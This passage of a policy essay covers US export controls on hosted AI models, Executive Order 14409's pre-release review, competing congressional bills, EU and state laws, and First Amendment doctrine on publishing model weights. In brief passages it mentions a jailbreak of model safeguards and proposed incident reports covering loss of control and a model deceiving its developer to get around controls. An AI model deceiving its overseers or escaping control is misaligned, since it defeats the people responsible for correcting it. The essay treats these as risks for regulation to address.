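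Even a well-drafted exception would be poorly matched to the danger. Just Security points out that export controls would end open access by forcing developers of open models to check who their users are, yet would do little about misuse inside the country. A domestic criminal is not a foreign person, so the rule would affect him only because developers find it easier to withhold the weights from everyone than to sort downloaders by nationality, as Anthropic found with its customers.

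Export controls are also harder to apply to foreign developers. In 2026, some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", as Lawfare reported, and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. Such measures could discourage American companies from hosting a Chinese model, but they could not stop a laboratory in China from publishing it or people elsewhere from downloading it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at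 the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced chips is presumably one, since training and running the largest models requires many of them.

### The five questions for export controls

The June order was based on national security, specifically an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence would get the models. Lutnick did not have to show that anyone had misused them. The same ground could apply to any model that is good at finding software flaws, so it matters whether officials treat similar models alike. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether his department had tested them all against one standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). At the time, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict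 comparable models. It was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's labelling of the company as a supply-chain risk, so it was reasonable to suspect favouritism.

The Commerce Department made the decision alone. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him about the analysis, he referred them to CAISI. According to Anthropic, CAISI thought highly of the safeguards. The government could have settled much of this by publishing a summary of the tests, without revealing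 how the jailbreak worked.

The order had no end date, and it lasted only 18 days because the two sides reached an agreement. A hold of that length is well within what the proportionality test can support. When Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he still reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

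The state paid nothing, and the export regulations offer no compensation to a company that loses sales or to its customers. An inventor under a patent secrecy order can at least claim it. Besides losing the service, customers faced compliance work. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models, because a foreign employee who used a model indirectly through such a tool might also break the rules. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 to repair software lost it for two weeks, and any estimate of the order's benefit to security has to include that loss.

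Judicial review was the weakest part, because the 2018 Act exempts export decisions from most of the ordinary rules for court review of federal agencies. A challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court to strike down the directive because it exceeded the 2018 Act and other statutes, the company argued (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). The government lifted the controls a week later, so it could argue that the court had nothing left to decide.

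BIS can threaten to use the power again without knowing whether a court would uphold it. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process in Executive Order 14409, which the president signed ten days before the directive. The threat is most credible against companies that host their models in the United States, because a single letter can take away their customers overnight, long before a judge reviews it.

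## Government review and approval before release

The voluntary review that Kessler mentioned comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over concerns that the order could hinder American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The final version cut the review period from a proposed 90 days to 30.

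### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model above the test's threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Because the test concerns only hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would escape review.

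Officials also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask officials whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security rules, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The order's 30 days come before the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", although summaries often treat them as a wait before public release. The order does not limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, and it gives no official the power to approve the public launch. A developer could run its own final tests during the same 30 days, so the review need not delay a release.

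Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later, when it issued the export directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from a left-leaning think tank, calls the government's actions a "stark contradiction" of section 3(c). The actions probably did not contradict it legally, but developers learned how little the clause protected them. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for 40 days.

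Other parts of the order could make a hold more useful. The order directed the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies to check software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also called on officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had shown the need for these measures, because its partners found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

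### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the directive against Anthropic. The company said it had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the launch. At the officials' request, it began with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media, because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

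The order's framework did not yet exist, as officials had until 1 August to finish it. The hold also came between the release to partners and the release to the public, a stage that the order does not regulate. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, points out that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ran out (De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). OpenAI's statement suggests that the company chose the early users and gave officials their names, but it is unclear whether the government could have refused any of them.

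A 12-day delay is short enough to pass the proportionality test if it did some good. Officials might have found a weakness in the safeguards, or the partners might have used the time to repair their software. But without a published account of the review, outsiders cannot tell whether either happened.

### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A nonprofit watchdog sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues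 To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

The framework reportedly exempts American open-weight models. If so, the government does not review these releases even though, unlike hosted models, nobody can withdraw them. The exemption is defensible while American open models are clearly weaker than closed ones, because they then add less risk. But this reasoning justifies exempting any weaker model, open or closed, and would no longer apply once an open model caught up.

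The government has also become less open about its tests. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments. The centre later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department.

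### Whether the review amounts to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, an official can refuse, and the company faces a penalty if it goes ahead anyway. Executive Order 14409 has none of these features. The Center for American Progress argues that the government has nevertheless created a licensing system in practice, because it decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. OpenAI changed its launch plans at the government's request two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose its customers overnight.

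*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article, adds that the order's design gives companies reasons to join even without threats. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a developer has to talk to the government to find out. Officials also help choose the early users, which makes joining a commercial advantage. The article also raises the possibility that the framework will become irrelevant if nothing forces developers to join.

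The White House denies that it is licensing models, and section 3(c) supports that denial as to the order's legal effect. For an American company with a hosted model, though, the arrangement works much like a licence. A developer that believes the government can shut down its service with one letter will wait for approval, whether or not a court would uphold the letter. The comparison is weaker in other respects, because GPT-5.6 is only one case and ended in approval, and a developer in China has no reason to take part.

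The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it objects that officials can restrict models without public rules. That makes the arrangement worse than an ordinary licence in one way, since licence applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" has since also told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

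### The bills before Congress

Congress began work on a statute in June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Their FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

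By early December, Congress had three main proposals. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

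The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which independent organisations would evaluate. Developers would have to wait even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, which is close to the strong version of the precautionary principle. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as making the Trump administration's current approach official. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had also called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

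**The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any deployment, including use by the developer's own staff. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions.

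The SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months. For more than a year, officials could therefore halt models without the ordinary testing system in place. The sponsors promise "due process" and say the emergency power targets a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Those protections would matter most in the first 18 months, when officials would have the least evidence on which to base their decisions.

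**The FRONTIER Act** is the least demanding of the three, and its revised version contains no binding federal safety standards. Like the MONITOR Act, it relies on independent evaluators. Under the July version, a new under secretary would license these evaluators and write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment (*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong).

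The July bill also required developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. Such incidents include the theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a planned test, to get around controls. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong essay, notes that most of these incidents must be reported even if they cause no harm. If a closed model's weights are stolen, the report could be the last warning before someone publishes them.

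The difference between approval and an emergency order matters most for open weights. A pre-release approval rule stops the developer from publishing until officials have reviewed the model. An emergency order works only if officials know a dangerous model is coming and act before the developer posts it. If they rely on incident reports from users, they will learn of the danger after the weights are public and can't be recalled. The SAFE AI Act's tests before deployment would presumably warn officials in time, provided that publishing weights counts as deployment.

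### European and state laws

The European Union's AI Act lets developers release a general-purpose model without prior approval. After release, the European Commission can request under Article 93 that a developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can also evaluate the model, and can fine a developer that ignores its request up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

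A recall of an open-weight model could reach the developer's page and the companies that serve the model to EU customers, but not copies already downloaded. The Commission can at least learn of some dangers early. It is the only enforcer of the rules on general-purpose models, and in its guidelines it counts serious security breaches involving a model as incidents that developers must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that neither these guidelines nor the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, is binding.

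According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state AI laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new advanced model, and usually have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation but has no power to block a release.

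The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

A disclosure law can still influence a release. If a developer's published framework rules out releasing models above a certain level of danger, California can penalise the developer for releasing one anyway. But developers write their own frameworks, and a cautious lawyer may advise them to promise very little.

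| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main tester | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | In effect | The government, if the developer agrees | Not under the order, though a request delayed GPT-5.6 |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Independent organisations | Yes, by refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Proposed | Independent organisations | Yes, if the model is dangerous |
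| EU AI Act | In force | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | They can restrict or recall a model, but prior approval is not required |
| California's SB 53 | In force | The developer | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | The developer | No |

### Which models to cover

Governments have often used training compute to decide which models a law covers, because a developer can calculate it before training begins. De Mooy notes that the EU sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while the June draft in Congress used 10^26. Llama 3.1, at about 3.8 × 10^25, would be above the EU threshold but below the one in the draft.

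Neither figure measures danger. Developers are learning to get the same abilities from less computing power, and further training can greatly improve a model at little cost. De Mooy therefore recommends using computing power only to decide which models need a closer look, and then testing what those models can do. She also wants officials to consider how the developer will release the model, including whether it plans to publish the weights.

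Executive Order 14409 relies on a test of abilities, which is better aimed at the danger, but developers can't know the threshold in advance. The government has handled this problem before in its export controls. For decades it published the limits, such as the length of encryption keys, but kept its methods of assessment secret. Officials could similarly announce that they review models able to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test exercises classified so that nobody can train a model to pass them.

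For open weights, the test should also cover the versions that others could make, as OpenAI's test of gpt-oss did.

### How dangerous a model must be

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that set a much higher bar for stopping a release. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the leaked text. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

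A precise threshold makes it harder for officials to block a model for political or commercial reasons. It would almost certainly have ruled out the June directive if Anthropic's account of the jailbreak was right. But it could also rule out justified action. Suppose criminals used a newly published model to attack 400 hospitals, costing each hospital $2 million. The $800 million total would be below the threshold even if officials could add the attacks together.

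The requirement that the risk be imminent is a bigger problem for open weights. Criminals may need months to adapt a published model, so the harm may not be imminent on the day of release, which is the last day an order could prevent it. A better standard would be whether serious harm is likely before the next comparable model becomes available, since withholding can make a difference only until then. This standard would also limit how long an order could last.

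Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. He thinks the company's business interests shaped the draft. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic described its proposals as sensible policies it had publicly advocated since June, but agreed to revise the draft after the criticism.

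### The risk of capture

A regulator can come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, a problem economists call capture. Large developers have an interest in how a licensing system is designed, because they can afford lawyers and safety teams that small competitors cannot. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. It may have been sincere, but requirements that it could easily meet would also have made it harder for others to enter the market.

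Letting developers choose their testers creates a similar risk. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule prevents developers from paying for a favourable result, but they may still stop hiring an evaluator who regularly finds problems. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tried to address this by requiring GAO, Congress's audit office, to report each year on whether the evaluators were still independent. It also gave evaluators broad immunity from lawsuits, with an exception for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026). Evaluators would therefore face little risk of being sued by victims for carelessly approving a dangerous model, but could still lose clients for being strict. It would be better for the regulator to collect the fees and assign an evaluator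 to each developer.

Government evaluators, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified information about what foreign armies and criminals are trying to do. But they can come under political pressure, and the White House's request to CAISI's successor shows how such pressure might begin. Congress could protect a testing centre by giving its director a fixed term and requiring it to publish its conclusions even if the Commerce Secretary disagreed.

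### Delay

Review can use up part of a developer's lead. If the developer gives the government the full 30 days and then limits the model to trusted partners for 12 days, as OpenAI did, the public gets the model after 42 days. Under the 90-day review in the earlier version of the order, the wait would have been 102 days. If a foreign competitor is 90 days behind, as one estimate of Chinese models suggests, the shorter process uses up nearly half of the lead and the longer one all of it. These figures assume that the developer does nothing else in that time, so it would lose less of its lead if it tested its own safeguards in parallel.

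The same estimate implies a limit on how long a review can be useful. If the competitor published its weights as soon as it caught up, a 102-day hold would last 12 days longer than the American lead.

Delay could be much worse if the regulator lacked staff. The July FRONTIER Act would have given the new under secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. The under secretary would also have had to license evaluators and read incident reports. A regulator with too few staff for this work may approve models without looking closely or leave applications waiting. Under the MONITOR Act, which requires approval, an unanswered application would block release just as a refusal would, but nobody would have to give a reason.

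De Mooy proposes a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. This works well for hosted models, but if open weights were released because an official missed a deadline, the release would be permanent. For open weights, the regulator should therefore be able to get one short extension if a judge or an official outside the agency agrees that the tests so far give a reason for it.

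### Favouritism, secrecy and the case for a statute

Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and whoever chooses the recipients can use it to reward friends. In hypothetical examples from the Center for American Progress, an administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The June directive against Anthropic had already raised a similar suspicion of favoritism, and nobody can rule it out without published criteria.

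De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations have early access and the government has never published how it selects them. Small firms and independent researchers are in a poor position to ask for access. A statute could require open applications and reserve some places for researchers and maintainers of free software.

Some secrecy is justified, because a published test could show criminals which attacks work or help developers train a model to pass. That argument does not justify withholding the names of the models reviewed, the length of each review or its outcome. De Mooy suggests publishing these as yearly statistics, with prompt notice of any restriction. A statute would not guarantee openness, though. The July version of the FRONTIER Act exempted evaluators' reports to the government from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would have depended on what officials and developers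 chose to publish.

The main advantage of a statute is that it lets a developer contest a decision. De Mooy asks for written reasons, redacted only for national security, and an appeal to another authority. The Center for American Progress adds access to the courts and a possible override by Congress, and wants the same safeguards for orders against open-weight models. An override would probably take too long to help with a hold of a few weeks, but it could end a restriction that officials kept renewing. Court review would be more useful if judges could see the classified test results in private. If they had to accept the government's description of the danger, they could check little more than whether officials had followed procedure.

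Critics of a statute can fairly object that it would make permanent a power that now rests on pressure and doubtful legal authority, and that a future administration would inherit it. OpenAI could in principle have refused the June request, but under the MONITOR Act it could not have launched without approval. However, a company whose service depends on the government's goodwill cannot realistically protect itself by refusing. A statute with a narrow ground and a short time limit would protect developers better in practice, even though it would give them fewer formal choices, provided the courts enforced those limits.

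## Constitutional limits on restricting release

A statute that let officials block a model's release would have to survive challenges under the US Constitution. The most obvious challenge would be under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, because posting model weights on a website looks much like publishing a document. A developer could also argue that the government had taken its property, that Congress had never authorized officials to block releases, or that officials were punishing the developer for its opinions.

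### Prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that stops speech before publication, rather than punishing it afterwards. American courts have been especially hostile to such orders since *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota statute let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge had used it against a Minneapolis weekly that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court struck down the statute five to four. The officials could still sue for libel, but the state could not silence the paper in advance. The Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

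In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three, holding in a short unsigned opinion that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. The best-known test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect any scheme for classifying AI research to face this test. They are probably right, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion.

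### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 the freelance writer Howard Morland finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy on 27 February and asked officials to check its accuracy. They concluded that much of it was Restricted Data, which the law treats as secret no matter who produces it, and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused the offer. The government sued on 8 March, and the next day Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

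In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid unworkable approaches and get the bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build a bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. The magazine argued that the information was already public. Warren, relying partly on the physicist Hans Bethe, answered that some of the key concepts were not. He added that picking out and combining the public facts had taken skill.

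The judge distinguished the Pentagon Papers because they described events three to twenty years old, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment, and no specific statute had prohibited their publication. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom but a later court could correct that, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he treated publishing the technical passages like publishing troop movements in wartime. He proposed a panel of five mediators and issued a preliminary injunction when the two sides did not agree to it.

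The injunction against *The Progressive* did not keep the information secret. In June the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, described in a talk recorded by MPR (1979) how a Milwaukee Sentinel reporter had researched thermonuclear weapons in public libraries for a week and published an article about them. The injunction prevented Knoll from telling his audience whether the article was accurate. Another newspaper, the Press Connection, later printed a letter about the bomb's design, and the government dropped the case. The injunction had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

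No higher court ever ruled on Warren's reasoning, and a trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. His argument about unequal mistakes would appeal to a government that wanted to stop a release of weights, because that is also irreversible. But unless the danger had to be well established, the argument would justify suppressing almost any speech that carried even a remote chance of catastrophe. Everybody knew the effects of the weapon in Warren's case, whereas a government lawyer would have to establish what a new model could do, mostly from test results. However, nobody can reconstruct a model's weights through library research, so an injunction against the only developer that had them might keep them private for longer.

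### When code counts as speech

Courts first considered whether software is speech in challenges to export controls on encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s, and the State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or his paper about it. He sued and won, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that source code keeps its protection even though a computer can also run it. The majority expressly did not rule on object code, which only a machine can readily use.

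The Ninth Circuit withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they ruled (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*). The opinion therefore has no legal force, although other courts often cite it and many programmers remember it as establishing that "code is speech".

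Two later decisions are binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit considered a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. It agreed that the program was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. That decision binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

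*Corley* is the more useful precedent for a government that wants to restrict weights, because it would help even if the developer proved that weights are speech. Mark and Scher list later cases in which courts also sided with the government, including one about exporting nuclear simulation software and one about code for making untraceable guns. The Supreme Court has not decided how far these precedents apply to model weights.

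### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that weights are a functional tool, not something people use to communicate with each other. Even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and learn what they mean. Weights mainly instruct a computer, which makes them more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein argues that weights would not count as speech just because they convey information about the model. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make the lock speech. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. On that view, a government could more easily stop a developer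 from publishing its weights than from publishing a paper on how it trained the model.

Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He points out that weights are data that encode a huge collection of human speech. The developer chooses and arranges that collection, and the Supreme Court protects editors who compile other people's speech, even when they use algorithms. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He also rejects the idea that speech must be readable in its raw form, since a digital photograph is also a list of numbers until a program decodes it.

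The photograph is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers can't be speech, but it is a less convincing comparison for a general-purpose model. Unlike a photographer, who knows what picture the file contains, a developer doesn't know most of what its model will tell people. Salib (2024) compares a model's answers to a child's speech, which is not the parents' expression. Even if the answers are not the developer's speech, users may have a right to receive them. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' access to foreign propaganda for the readers' sake. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, goes further, arguing that AI output is itself speech and that letting the government choose what AI may answer would be worse than the alternative.

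Whether the First Amendment protects the release of weights may also depend on how people use them. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban a video game by calling its object code a mere tool, and that restricting weights might similarly violate the rights of people who need them to use a model. He adds that most users do not need the weights because they can use a hosted model. A hosted model is enough for somebody who wants help with an essay, but not for a researcher who wants to study how the model works or a user whose access the host has cut off. Rozenshtein also imagines someone who publishes weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, though the government could still win if it had an important reason for the restriction that was unrelated to the protest.

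Both sides would condemn a ban on models that generate criticism of the president, whatever the legal status of model weights. The government's purpose therefore matters at least as much as that status. A ban based on a model's ability to break into computers is much easier to defend than one based on the political views in its output.

### A ban above a danger threshold

Suppose Congress banned publishing the weights of a model that could break into a well-defended network without human help. The level of scrutiny, which is the standard a court would use to review the ban, would depend on how the court classified it.

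| Classification of the ban | What the government must show | Probable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A rule about conduct that does not affect speech | A rational connection to a legitimate aim | The ban survives |
| A content-neutral rule that affects speech incidentally (intermediate scrutiny) | An important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and a restriction not much broader than needed | The ban probably survives |
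| A rule based on the content of speech (strict scrutiny) | A compelling aim and a narrowly tailored restriction | Uncertain |
| A classic prior restraint | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm, on Stewart's test | The ban probably fails |

*AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, 2024) makes the best case for intermediate scrutiny. It defends SB 1047, a California bill that never became law. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to certify that a model lacked extremely hazardous capabilities or take precautions against their use. In practice, a developer that could do neither could not have published the weights. Salib and colleagues compare this restriction to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies. They would object if officials rejected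 every certificate unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet.

Mark and Scher are less confident that a court would treat such a law as neutral, because many safety tests examine text. If a model failed because it wrote instructions for a biological weapon, a judge could reasonably conclude that the law restricted particular content. A hacking test is easier to present as neutral, since the examiner doesn't have to judge the model's words to check whether it got into the network.

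Under strict scrutiny, the government would probably cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to organisations on the government's terrorism list, without requiring proof that the organisations were about to attack the United States. The case helps the government because the harm from a published model also depends on what someone later does with it. But *Holder* concerned help given directly to listed organisations, which the Court distinguished from independent speech, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone is not working with any particular criminal.

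The ban would also have to fit the danger. It would be too broad if it covered a model no more dangerous than ones already available to download, and suspiciously narrow if it exempted equally capable models from favoured companies. A ban with an expiry date would be easier to defend than a permanent one. Stewart's test would still be very hard to meet for hacking, because the harm happens only if criminals obtain the model, adapt it and succeed in their attacks. Strong evidence that a model could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus might come closer to meeting it.

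### Licensing with the Freedman safeguards

Congress could require a licence for each release instead of banning a whole class of models. The Supreme Court set conditions for licensing speech in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), after Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved the film. The Court overturned his conviction anyway, because the censors could hold up a film without a prompt ruling from a judge. It required three safeguards:

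1. The censor has to go to court and prove that the state may suppress the film.
2. Any hold before the ruling is brief, lasts for a fixed period and only preserves the existing situation.
3. The court decides promptly.

Other cases require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse a licence just because they dislike the applicant. Mark and Scher think an approval system for AI models could meet these conditions. They also note that the Supreme Court has not required the full *Freedman* procedure for content-neutral permits, such as those for events in a park.

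Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (October 2026) proposes building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court might otherwise strike down the whole system just when officials needed it to stop a dangerous release.

Suppose a developer submits an open-weight model on 1 March and the regulator has 30 days to test it. If the regulator objects, it must bring its evidence to a federal judge by 31 March. The judge can hear classified evidence in private and has 14 days to rule. The weights stay private until then, so that a judge can review the evidence before an irreversible release. The developer may publish them on 14 April unless the government has proved its case. The process takes at most 44 days, excluding any appeal.

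The existing federal review has few of these safeguards. Its threshold is classified, its framework is unpublished, and a developer has no set route to a judge. The government can answer that the review is voluntary. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use threats against companies to suppress speech they dislike. If publishing weights is speech, a developer that delayed a release under threat could argue that the request was really an order.

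### Payment for trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned the safety data that pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency. In 1978 Congress let the agency disclose much of this data and use one company's data to assess a competitor's product. Monsanto argued that this destroyed the value of its secrets.

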